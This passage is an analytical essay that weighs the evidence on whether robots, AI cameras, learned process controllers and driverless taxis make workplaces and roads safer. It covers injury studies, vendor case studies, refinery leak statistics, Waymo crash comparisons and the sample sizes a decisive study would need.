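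Two checks support the result. Injuries had not fallen faster between 1996 and 2001 in the areas that gained more robots after 2005. The effect also appeared in manufacturing, where most of the robots were, but not in retail or services.

OSHA's records separate injuries that led to days off from those that led only to restricted work or a transfer. Subtracting one of the study's estimates from the other gives the effect on the second group alone. That group roughly corresponds to the non-severe injuries at Amazon.

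| Type of injury | Amazon's robotic centres, compared with traditional ones | American workplaces, for 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Worker missed days | −40% | No clear effect |
| Restricted work or transfer only | +77% (all non-severe injuries) | About −48% |

The finding of "no clear effect" is consistent with anything from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 18%. Gihleb and colleagues also note that an earlier researcher doubted the quality of the records of days off.

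Much of the difference probably comes from the jobs the robots do. Factory robots do tasks that wear people out, such as welding, painting and carrying materials. The study found fewer people in physically demanding occupations where robots spread. Amazon's robots bring work to a person faster than that person could fetch it. The study's robot count may also leave out machines like Amazon's, because the industry body that supplied it excludes automated storage systems.

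The headline effect is also larger than the effect over the period studied, when robots increased by only 0.37 per 1,000 workers. That increase implies about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers, or 5% of the average. The sample over-represents large employers in hazardous industries, excludes mining and ends in 2011.

### Effects outside work

Gihleb and colleagues also studied effects outside the workplace. The same increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by 10.5% and the number of days on which people reported poor mental health by 15%. Suicides did not rise significantly. The researchers suspect the cause was job loss or the fear of it. A factory's injury rate can't show this harm, because it leaves out anyone who no longer works there.

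The figures on deaths need checking. The study gives an average of 391 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000 people, which would be about half of all American deaths in those years. If the mistake is only in the units, the percentage could still be right.

In Germany, where robots were more common, the researchers followed 6,228 people over time and found no significant harm to mental health. Disability fell by 5% for a typical increase in exposure to robots. German manufacturers had introduced robots without large job losses, so the harm in America may have come from how companies and the labour market responded to them.

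In *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic (2025) found similar results in European Union manufacturing from 2011 to 2019. Injuries fell by about 2% for every 10% increase in robots, while deaths fell by less than 0.1%. The benefit appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong protection for workers. In Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*, they say that newer production equipment, better ergonomics and training, which companies often introduce along with robots, may have contributed to the declines.

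### What carries over to AI

Most of these robots are not learned systems, and none of these studies separates the robots that learn from those that don't.

The effects on workers should still carry over to robots with learned software. Whatever software the robot uses, workers are spared strain when they no longer lift heavy boxes and get tired when they have to pick 400 items an hour. The studies are much less informative about mistakes, because injury records from conventional robots don't show how often a robot with learned software would misjudge an unfamiliar object and hurt somebody.

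Hardly anyone has measured the effect of AI itself on injuries. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, searched for studies that compared injuries, illness or deaths with and without an AI safety tool. Only two of 1,255 articles qualified, and one of those was of low quality. The other was a 12-week trial of a chatbot that sent stretching exercises to Japanese engineers and clerks. The share with severe neck, shoulder or back symptoms fell from 77% to 33% with the chatbot and from 76% to 67% without it. This is a good result for office workers, but it has little bearing on hazards such as forklifts.

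The reviewers rejected about 35 articles that studied a workplace AI safety tool but did not measure whether it affected workers' health. They last updated their search in January 2024, so they would have missed newer trials. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) claims to provide the first causal evidence on how AI safety systems affect workers' views of their jobs. Those views matter for whether workers accept such systems, but they are not a measure of injuries.

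### Cameras installed after a bad year

Companies that sell AI cameras report large improvements. Intenseye says that recordable injuries fell by 24% at Coats, a textile manufacturer with over 18,000 employees. *Near-misses down 66% without a single new safety officer*, a case study from the software company Viso, reports 68% fewer unsafe events at a manufacturer that began with a three-month trial at one selected site. Both claims compare results before and after the cameras were installed, and injuries can fall over such a period for other reasons.

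One reason is regression to the mean. Suppose a factory averages four injuries a year. One year it has eight, mostly through bad luck, and the managers respond by installing cameras. The next year it has four again, and the supplier can advertise a 50% reduction, even though injuries would probably have fallen without the cameras.

Suppose a company has 100 such factories and injuries happen at random. In a typical year, about 11 will have seven or more injuries, averaging nearly eight. If the company puts cameras in those 11, their injuries will probably fall by almost half the following year, even if the cameras have no effect. Injuries at the other 89 will rise slightly on average, because their low numbers were also partly due to chance.

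Changed reporting can have the same effect. If workers report 80% of their injuries before cameras are installed and only 60% afterwards, perhaps because they fear being blamed for what the footage shows, recorded injuries fall by 25% even if just as many people are hurt. Nothing suggests that this happened at Coats, but a change of that size could produce the 24% drop recorded there. Cameras can also raise the count by capturing injuries that workers would not have reported.

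Another problem with counts of unsafe events is that the same software is used both to prevent the events and to count them. The count can fall because workers drive more carefully, because they have learned where the cameras are, or because an engineer has lowered the software's sensitivity to reduce false alarms.

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't would create a different bias. *Differences in firm-level AI use for health and safety* (Institute for Work & Health, 2025) reports a Canadian survey of safety professionals. A quarter said their organisations used AI for safety, and large or highly hazardous organisations were the most likely to do so. Such organisations might have higher injury rates than average even if the AI worked well.

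Driver monitoring has better evidence, because researchers have tested it against a control group. In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2017) studied 315 vehicles at two American companies, in local trucking and oil and gas support. In one period, a light in the cab warned drivers about harsh manoeuvres. In another, supervisors also coached them using video of risky driving. With the lights alone, risky driving did not fall significantly more than in the control group, which also improved. With coaching added, the odds of risky driving fell to about half those in the control group.

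Without the control group, a supplier could have credited its warning lights with the whole improvement. The study also suggests that much of the benefit came from the conversation with a supervisor. But it is only indirect evidence for cameras that use AI to spot tired drivers, because it measured risky driving rather than crashes, and a device that detects harsh braking doesn't need machine learning.

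### The Verdantix study of 22 sites

The most impressive financial figure for AI cameras is a 129% return on investment over three years, which the World Economic Forum (2026) attributes to a study by the research firm Verdantix. The Forum describes the study as an evaluation of computer vision "across 22 manufacturing sites", which sounds as if it measured injuries at those sites.

The 22 sites belong to a hypothetical company. According to Intenseye's *The business case for proactive safety*, Verdantix interviewed Intenseye's customers and combined their experiences into a model manufacturer with $5.5 billion in annual revenue. The model company starts with cameras at three sites and has them at seven in the second year and 22 in the third. Over the three years, it gains about $1.8 million in benefits and spends about $0.8 million, for a net gain of about $1 million, or 129% of the cost.

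Most of the benefit comes from injuries and deaths that the model assumes the cameras will prevent. Intenseye calls these "anticipated savings" in its summary, but does not state how many injuries they represent or the value assigned to each one. The model compares an imaginary company using the cameras with the same company managing safety by hand, so there is no control group. If customers' injuries fell only because the previous year had been unusually bad, their interviews could have led the model to include that fall in the cameras' benefit.

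Intenseye labels the work a "study for Intenseye" and describes Verdantix as independent, but doesn't say who paid for it. Verdantix has a similar arrangement with another supplier, Wolters Kluwer, which promotes a calculator under the same "Verified Value Delivery" name. Verdantix built that calculator from the experience of customers who use Wolters Kluwer's safety software. Customers who agree to an interview are probably happier with a product than those who have stopped using it.

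The model could still be roughly right. The cameras would lose money only if more than half of the estimated benefits disappeared, although the costs exclude any new camera hardware. But the modelled company has only 0.53 recordable injuries a year per 100 workers, so a site with 500 workers would expect two or three a year. A real company like this would need to pool data from many sites, with and without cameras, to tell whether the cameras had prevented injuries or the difference was due to chance.

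## What refineries, chemical plants and offshore installations have measured

Companies that run refineries, chemical plants and offshore installations have published several figures for the steam, chemicals or money AI saves them, but almost nothing on how it changes the risk of a fire or explosion. Industry bodies publish counts of serious leaks, but don't identify which sites use AI.

### How software sets valves and targets

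Most automatic valves in a process plant use PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control. The controller compares a measurement with a target, then moves the valve according to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. An operator or software can set the target. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and sends new targets to the PID controllers in real time. It then measures the result and adjusts the targets again. Engineers call this closed-loop optimisation, because nobody has to approve each change.

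Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, explains that APC reduces deviations and so lets a plant run closer to its limits (Yokogawa, 2022). Its customers can therefore make the same trade as the managers in the earlier temperature example, who used a steadier controller to justify a higher target.

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. The software tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and gradually chooses actions that lead to high scores more often. Random experiments on a real plant would be dangerous, so engineers train the software on a simulator. The trained controller can then send target values to PID controllers, as APC does, or move the valves itself.

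Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed Yokogawa's algorithm with the company, calls the design of the reward the key to the method. An invented example shows why. Suppose a column recovers more waste heat if its liquid level may drift from the target. Engineers give the controller *kd* points for the heat it recovers at a drift of *d* centimetres, and subtract *wd*² points for the drift itself. The reward is

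*kd* − *wd*²,

which is highest when *d* = *k*/(2*w*). With *k* = 4 and *w* = 1, the controller learns to let the level drift by 2 centimetres. If the engineers halve the penalty *w*, the drift doubles to 4. By choosing *w*, they have decided how much safety margin to exchange for energy, and a manager who sees only the lower steam bill may not realise it.

### Four years on one distillation column

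The most detailed public case is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, which belonged to JSR until April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. A sudden change in the weather could upset this balance. Neither conventional PID control nor advanced process control (APC) had been able to maintain it.

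Engineers trained a controller on a simulator of the plant. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the settings they accepted. On 17 January 2022, the controller began moving the valves itself and ran for 35 days without an operator taking over. All the product met its specification.

After the first trial, the controller resumed work following a maintenance shutdown. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after it had kept working through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, and Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, reported no problems with the model in that time.

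According to Yokogawa (2023), the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, but a footnote limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that steam were a tenth of the plant's total, the whole plant would save 4%. ENEOS Materials chose this column because conventional control had failed there, and it did not want to replace PID control or APC where they already worked well. Savings on an ordinary column would probably be smaller.

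The plant kept its other safeguards. Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, and operators can switch it off. The existing alarms still work, as do the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". This is direct control on the earlier scale of authority, with the protective layers left in place, much as Koelemij recommends. The companies don't say in their accounts whether those layers use their own level sensors, which matters because one bad transmitter gave several safeguards false readings at Texas City.

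Yokogawa claims that the controller improved safety by sparing operators the manual work, which reduced stress and prevented mistakes. This is plausible, because an adjustment every 15 minutes means about 35,000 adjustments a year, each with some chance of error. But Yokogawa doesn't report how many mistakes operators used to make, or how often alarms sounded or interlocks tripped before and after the change. Plant control systems normally log alarms, so ENEOS Materials could probably compare at least the alarm counts.

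Whether operators can still run the column by hand is a harder question. If they switch the controller off, they have to, because conventional automation could not run the column alone. In 2022, the operators who had been adjusting its valves every 15 minutes could manage that. Four years later, some of them will have lost practice, and newer staff may never have done it. Bainbridge warned that automation would erode operators' skills in this way. The simulator that trained the controller could also keep operators in practice.

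### What other companies say they gain

Yokogawa's algorithm also controls part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several trained AI agents run the unit that removes acid gases by washing the gas with amine, a solvent that absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes this unit as among the most energy-intensive parts of gas processing. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity. Operators also intervened much less often, and the process became more stable. Greater stability could make the plant safer, but the companies did not say how much more stable the process became, and they were still evaluating the system.

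The largest recent figure is Honeywell's forecast, made on 26 October 2026, that its Forge Plant Cognition software could earn the Dangote refinery in Nigeria more than $60 million a year. The forecast is based on preliminary data, excludes the cost of installing the software and comes with no guarantee. It assumes a gain of more than 29 cents a barrel with the refinery at full capacity, so the benefit would be smaller at lower output. At 650,000 barrels a day, 29 cents a barrel comes to about $69 million a year, which is consistent with the forecast.

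The uses Honeywell describes for the software are mostly advice, such as finding bottlenecks and suggesting corrective actions, even though the company contrasts it with AI that mainly analyses data and makes recommendations. Chemical Processing also reports that the system will help engineers evaluate possible adjustments. If it works this way, a person will still have to accept a wrong output before it can affect the plant.

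The estimate will be difficult to check afterwards. Dangote plans to expand the refinery to 1.4 million barrels a day by 2028, according to Nairametrics' *Honeywell deploys AI at Dangote Refinery, targets $60 million in annual benefits* (2026). Construction on that scale will change both output and accident risk, whatever the software does.

One supplier does give a safety-related figure. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a control platform that makes recommendations and some automated decisions, after a proof of concept with the plastics producer Borouge International. Pune Prahar's *Honeywell Introduces Experion Cognition to Deliver Autonomous Control Room Operations* reports that in several pilots the platform predicted alarm incidents 5–10 minutes ahead on average. That could be very useful, since operators in the earlier temperature example had only 6–12 minutes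 to deal with a cooling failure. But the warning time means little without the share of incidents the software missed and the number of false warnings it gave.

| Site or product | Authority | Reported benefit | Kind of figure | Safety figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Direct control | 40% less of the steam used to hold the level | Self-reported, from a year-long test | None |
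| Aramco, Fadhili | Direct control | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity | Self-reported, initial | None |
| Dangote refinery | Mostly advice | Over $60 million a year before costs | Supplier's estimate | None |
| Honeywell's Experion Cognition | Advice and some automated decisions | "Potential" for a significant rise in efficiency | Self-reported, from a proof of concept | Predictions 5–10 minutes before alarm incidents |
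| Equinor's machine monitoring | Analysis | $120 million since 2020 | Self-reported | None |

No company in the table reports that an outside auditor checked its figure. The savings at Yokkaichi and Fadhili are still reasonably credible, because a plant can meter steam directly and the companies say what they measured. The Dangote estimate is less credible until the refinery has used the software for a while.

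### Four tiers of process safety events

The industry's published leak counts follow API RP 754, the four-tier American standard that grew out of the Texas City investigation. Tier 1 covers the most severe releases, which AFPM's *Health & Safety* describes as events with significant consequences such as injuries, deaths, major property damage or effects on the community. A large enough release counts as Tier 1 even if nobody gets hurt. Tier 2 covers smaller releases.

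Tier 3 includes demands on safety systems, such as conditions that call for an automatic shutdown. Tier 4 tracks whether staff carry out safety work such as training, inspections and repairs. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) uses the same four tiers for oil and gas production.

Companies mostly keep their Tier 3 and 4 data to themselves. This makes AI's effect on safety harder to study, because a better controller would probably reduce trip demands long before it visibly reduced serious leaks.

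The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes the refining figures each year. Its rates are events per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

| American refineries | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 events | 106 | 84 | 85 | 90 | 77 |
| Tier 1 rate | 0.0749 | 0.0548 | 0.0612 | 0.0654 | 0.0574 |
| Tier 2 events | 315 | 260 | 182 | 234 | 182 |
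| Tier 2 rate | 0.2226 | 0.1695 | 0.1311 | 0.1699 | 0.1356 |

The 2025 figures cover 92 refineries with 94% of American capacity. The Tier 1 rate fell by 12% from the year before and the Tier 2 rate by 20%, but these falls are weak evidence that AI made refineries safer. A count of about 80 independent events typically varies by about nine through chance alone, so the fall in Tier 1 events from 90 to 77 is unremarkable. The Tier 2 drop is harder to attribute to chance, but refineries also had 182 Tier 2 events in 2020, and the count rose to 219 the next year.

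API warns against reading much into a single year and recommends a five-year average. For Tier 1, that average fell by a third between 2012 and 2025, but most of the improvement came early, and the average rose from 0.0606 in 2020 to 0.0655 in 2025. AFPM's claim that Tier 1 rates halved in a decade depends heavily on the starting year. API's yearly rates fell 53% from 2011 to 2025, but 23% from 2012 to 2025.

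American petrochemical plants improved similarly early on. Their five-year average Tier 1 rate fell from 0.0978 in 2015 to 0.0689 in 2022, according to AFPM figures, with little change over the last three of those years.

This plateau is weak evidence against AI. If a tenth of refineries adopted a system that cut their Tier 1 rate by 30%, the national rate would fall by only 3%, or two or three events a year, which would be too small to distinguish from the usual variation. Ageing equipment or the loss of experienced staff could also cancel out a real benefit. The figures are, however, evidence against the idea that new technology has already made American refineries much safer than they were in 2016.

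Hours worked are also a poor denominator for judging how automation affects safety. If a refinery cuts its working hours by 10% and has the same number of leaks, its leak rate per hour worked rises by 11%, although the neighbours face the same danger. AFPM's figures show that hours at the reporting refineries fell by 14% between 2012 and 2022, partly because fewer refineries took part. Dividing API's Tier 1 events by the number of refineries avoids this problem and gives 0.88 per refinery in 2016 and 0.84 in 2025, so the plateau remains.

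### Deaths and leaks in oil and gas production

IOGP's members recorded 52 deaths in 2025 (Frost, 2026, *Monthly Reflections June 2026*), up from 32 in 2024 (JPT, *Report Presents Complex Safety Picture as Fatalities Rise but Fatality Rate Dips*). Members also worked 7% fewer hours, so the death rate rose by 75%, while the rate of recordable injuries fell by 6%. A company that judged its AI by injuries alone could therefore have reported an improvement in a year when more people died.

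The number of Tier 1 events did not change, but fewer people died in process accidents than in 2024. How many people a serious leak kills depends on whether the gas ignites and who is nearby. Frost adds that three accidents in about five weeks of 2026, involving lifeboat maintenance, process safety and a helicopter, killed 30 people.

Counts for a single company are even less stable. Equinor recorded six oil and gas leaks in 2025, according to JPT's *Equinor Reports Increase in Safety for 2025*. Equinor's *Second quarter 2026 safety results* (2026) reported nine leaks in the 12 months to the end of March 2026 and five in the 12 months to the end of June. If Equinor had installed a new AI system in April, it could have advertised a 44% reduction in leaks within three months, even though the drop is not good evidence that the company became that much safer in one quarter.

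### Norway's annual risk survey

Norway probably has the most complete public record of offshore risk. The regulator, Havtil, began its annual survey because nobody knew how the industry's restructuring in the late 1990s had affected safety. The survey combines injuries and near misses with data on safety barriers and maintenance, as Vinnem (2025) describes in *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas*.

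Havtil (2026) counted five hydrocarbon leaks above 0.1 kilograms a second on the Norwegian shelf in 2025, the same as in 2024. None ignited, and nobody died in an accident there that year. There were 32 near misses, excluding helicopter incidents, that could have become major accidents, though Havtil's press release gives 34. The total has been roughly level since 2013.

Havtil also weights each near miss by how many people it might have killed, so one serious well incident can outweigh many small leaks. This weighted indicator has improved over the long run and fell in 2025, but it has levelled off in recent years. Havtil concludes that further systematic improvement has become harder.

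The maintenance figures are more worrying. Companies spent more hours on maintenance in 2024 and 2025 than in earlier years, yet the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025. Several installations missed their own schedules for safety-critical work. In the survey's questionnaire, more than 40% of employees said poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe. Such problems can build up while the leak count stays at five, because an untested valve may not be needed for years.

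Havtil doesn't link the backlog to AI, and heavy activity in the industry is a more obvious explanation. But the backlog matters for companies that use AI to plan maintenance, because even if a model correctly identifies which machine needs attention first, the machine can still fail if nobody has time to repair it.

Havtil's director general, Sigve Knudsen, says in the press release that many companies are introducing new solutions and efficiency measures to become more profitable. He thinks this can be good, but only if they give safety enough weight in their decisions. The survey could eventually show whether they did, if Havtil also recorded which installations had made such changes.

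### No comparison of sites with and without AI

API, AFPM, IOGP and Havtil don't publish separate accident or leak rates for sites with and without AI. API reports totals for the refining industry, and AFPM separates refining from petrochemicals. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) divides events by location, activity, consequence and the material released. IOGP members submit their data voluntarily, so the results may not represent the whole industry. Havtil finds large differences between types of installation in how well their barriers work, but it doesn't compare installations by AI use.

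The British HSE study described earlier has the opposite gap: it recorded how organisations used AI but not their accident rates. Without data on both for the same sites, nobody can tell whether a plant with a learned controller leaks more or less often than a similar plant without one.

Trade advice on judging AI has begun to cover more than savings. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, suggests checking whether reports lead to action, whether companies complete corrective actions faster and whether safety staff spend more time in the field. These measures belong with Tier 4. A company could collect them within months to see whether AI had improved safety work, but it would still have to find out whether that work prevented leaks.

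### Sphera's survey of 300 professionals

A widely publicised survey by the software company Sphera seems to show safety declining as AI use rises. Sphera questioned 300 senior process safety professionals in six industrial economies. Industrial News' *AI adoption rises as process safety pressures deepen* (2025) reports that 42% were using AI or planning to. Confidence in reducing exposure to major accident hazards fell from 35% in 2024 to 27% in 2025.

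The fall may be more than sampling error. If Sphera had surveyed 300 randomly chosen people each year, chance alone would produce a change of more than about seven percentage points only one time in 20. But respondents to an industry survey aren't a random sample, and a change in who answered could also explain the fall.

Even if confidence did fall, AI may not be the cause. The 42% includes people who had only made plans, and fewer than a quarter had applied AI directly to safety programmes. Other problems could worry even safety managers who have never used AI. Sphera points to old equipment, the loss of experienced workers and more complex operations, and Lehmann reports in *Top 3 things you need to know about AI in Process Safety* that half of respondents named training and competency as their greatest barrier.

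A better test would compare the confidence of AI users with that of non-users. The nearest comparison available is between companies that use outside providers to manage process safety and those that manage it themselves. Companies with outside providers were more likely to use AI (52% compared with 29%) and were also more confident. If AI reduced confidence, we would expect the opposite. But these companies may also be larger or richer, so the comparison doesn't show that AI increased confidence either.

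Confidence is also a poor substitute for a count of accidents. In 2025, Sphera's respondents became less confident, while the Tier 1 rate at American refineries fell. The respondents and the refineries are different groups, so the two results don't contradict each other, but opinion and leak rates can move in different directions. Lower confidence can even be a good sign if managers have begun to notice hazards they used to miss. BP's executives failed to notice such hazards before Texas City.

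Sphera sells process safety software, including AI tools, and Lehmann is one of its vice presidents. A survey that finds growing danger and presents AI as part of the answer helps Sphera sell its products. The percentages may still be accurate, but they would be much more informative if Sphera asked the same companies each year when they began using AI and how many Tier 1 and Tier 2 events they had.

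## What evidence would settle the question

If companies compared plants that use AI with plants that don't, they would learn how AI affects output long before they learned how it affects safety. A standard calculation shows how much longer the safety result would take.

### Sixteen months or 3,500 plant-years

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, counting errors in both directions. They also want at least an 80% chance (called power) of detecting the effect they are looking for. If the estimate is normally distributed, the true effect must therefore be about 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error, the typical error that chance introduces into the estimate.

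Suppose a plant's monthly output has a standard deviation of *σ*, and a new controller raises the average by *δ*. With *n* months before the change and *n* after it, the standard error of the difference is *σ*√(2/*n*). Setting *δ* equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × (*σ*/*δ*)².

If *σ* and *δ* are both 5% of average output, *n* is 15.7, so the plant needs 16 months of data on each side. It already has the earlier months on file and only has to wait for the later ones. Detecting a 10% rise would take about four months of data on each side.

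This assumes that monthly outputs are independent and that nothing else changed. If each month's output has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, the plant needs about three times as many months of data. Engineers can shorten the wait by adjusting for feed quality or by switching the controller on and off.

Serious events need a different formula because they are counts. If they happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Let the comparison group expect *N* events, and let AI multiply the rate by *r*, so that an AI group of the same size expects *rN*. The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts then has a variance of about 1/*N* + 1/(*rN*), and the same requirement of 2.8 standard errors gives

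*N* = 2.8² × (1 + 1/*r*)/(ln *r*)².

The table applies both formulas, assuming one serious event per ten plant-years.

| Effect to detect | Needed in each group | Exposure in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises by 5% | 16 months | 16 months at one plant |
| Serious events halve | 49 expected events without AI | 490 plant-years |
| Serious events fall by 20% | 354 expected events without AI | About 3,500 plant-years |
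| Serious events fall by 4.8% | About 6,750 expected events without AI | About 67,500 plant-years |

The last row shows the break-even fall for a 5% rise in output. No industry could detect a fall that small by counting serious accidents. Accidents also tend to cluster at badly run sites, which raises all three safety figures. If the variance of accident counts is twice the mean, a study needs twice as many events.

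A study that finds no safety effect may have been too small to detect one. If AI halves serious events from an expected ten per 100 plant-years to five, a company that compares 100 plant-years with AI and 100 without has only about a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result. If it records eight events with AI and ten without, the data are consistent with anything from a two-thirds reduction to a doubling. Those results would not justify a manager's conclusion that AI made no difference or a supplier's claim of a 20% improvement.

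### A learned system with enough exposure

Driverless taxis show what evidence can be gathered when accidents are common enough to count. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs cars with no human driver aboard, using software that relies heavily on machine learning. Waymo says the cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

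Waymo estimates how many crashes ordinary drivers would have had over the same distance, starting from police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe how they matched these data to Waymo's vehicle types, roads and locations. The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For injuries of any severity, it also allows for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

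| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The counts are derived from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. Chance probably doesn't explain the first row, because a fleet with three crashes is unlikely to have a true average above about nine.

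Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The study still depends on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the companies.

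The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so it is very unreliable.

Even 271 million miles are too few to judge deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither directly Waymo's fault. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that this is a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But a fatal crash often involves two vehicles, so the average vehicle is in one more often than once per 80 million miles. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles, which would be about 2.8 times in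 127 million. Two fatal crashes are too few for either comparison to show whether Waymo or human drivers are safer.

Detecting a halving of the fatal crash rate would take about 1.5 billion miles of driving, enough for about 33 expected fatal crashes, if the human benchmark adds almost no uncertainty. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Zipper's readers a similar figure of around 2 billion miles.

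### What the critics dispute

Much of the dispute is about the benchmark. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a 2026 preprint, ranks studies that account for exposure above raw incident reports, but warns that their validity depends on how researchers build the comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to busy districts and Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the city, and the figures from Teoh and colleagues imply 76% fewer, so the choice of benchmark changes the size of the benefit but not its direction.

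Empty cars also lower the injury count. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from all American operators with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. But they can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

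Other critics object to averaging over different versions of the software. Koopman thinks companies should restart the mileage count after a major update, since a faulty new version could be much more dangerous than the old one. Waymo replies that dividing up the miles would reduce statistical power. More than four-fifths of its miles date from 2025 or later, so the average mostly reflects recent versions, but it doesn't show how safe a future version will be. Missy Cummings of George Mason University also wants to know how often remote staff help the cars. Without that figure, the results apply to the whole service, not just the software.

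Some researchers would compare Waymo with professional drivers. In July 2026, Hunter College researchers and a campaign group claimed in Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* that Waymo's rate of severe crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars, although its overall rate of injury crashes was 67% lower. The severe-crash comparison used only three Waymo crashes and 16 by for-hire cars, so Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than half the for-hire rate to about five times it. The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis. They cited discrepancies in city agencies' crash data and problems with the definitions, according to an editor's note in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026).

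Zipper's last objection is that robotaxis may lead to more driving. Waymo says total traffic would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the safety benefit, which understates its case. By the break-even formula, the benefit of an 82% lower crash rate would disappear only if robotaxis drove about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, claims a reduction of about 80–90% on a wide range of measures. The evidence supports The Argument on injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, but Zipper is right about deaths. Neither can say how another company's cars would perform. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) could not include Waymo's rivals because they don't publish enough mileage, and it calls for better federal monitoring.

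### Why a refinery cannot copy the method

Human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes over Waymo's mileage. If a refinery has a one-in-fifty chance each year of an explosion on the scale of Texas City, it would take 2,900 refinery-years to expect the same number of explosions. Society may be willing to learn from crashes that mostly injure one or two people, but it can't wait for dozens of explosions to find out whether a controller is safe.

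Waymo can also add up miles from thousands of cars that run much the same software, whereas the Yokkaichi controller's four good years are weak evidence about a controller trained for a different column. Waymo's cars can be compared with human drivers on the same streets, but the Yokkaichi column has no manually operated equivalent to compare it with.

Road crashes and process-plant leaks are also recorded differently. American police log crashes whether or not a computer was driving, and federal rules require companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Leak counts for process plants don't show which plants have a learned controller, but that would be fairly easy to change. Companies could also publish the data behind their results, as Waymo does, so that outsiders can repeat the calculations.

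### A study that could decide the matter

A study of process plants would have to pool sites from many companies and count events more common than explosions. The 92 American refineries in the industry's 2025 figures had 259 Tier 1 and Tier 2 leaks, about 2.8 each. If half of the refineries used learned controllers, each half would average about 130 leaks a year if AI had no effect. The study could detect a 20% reduction in just under three years. Detecting the same reduction in the more severe Tier 1 leaks alone would take about nine years, although detecting a halving of them would take about 15 months. These are minimum times, because leaks cluster and refineries would not all start at once.

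A staggered start would make the study more convincing. Researchers could draw lots to decide which refineries switch on their controllers first, then compare them with those still waiting. A new regulation or a change in the oil price would affect both groups. Drawing lots would also stop companies from starting with sites that had just had a bad year, where regression to the mean could be mistaken for a benefit of the controller. Every site would get the controller eventually, so companies might be more willing to take part.

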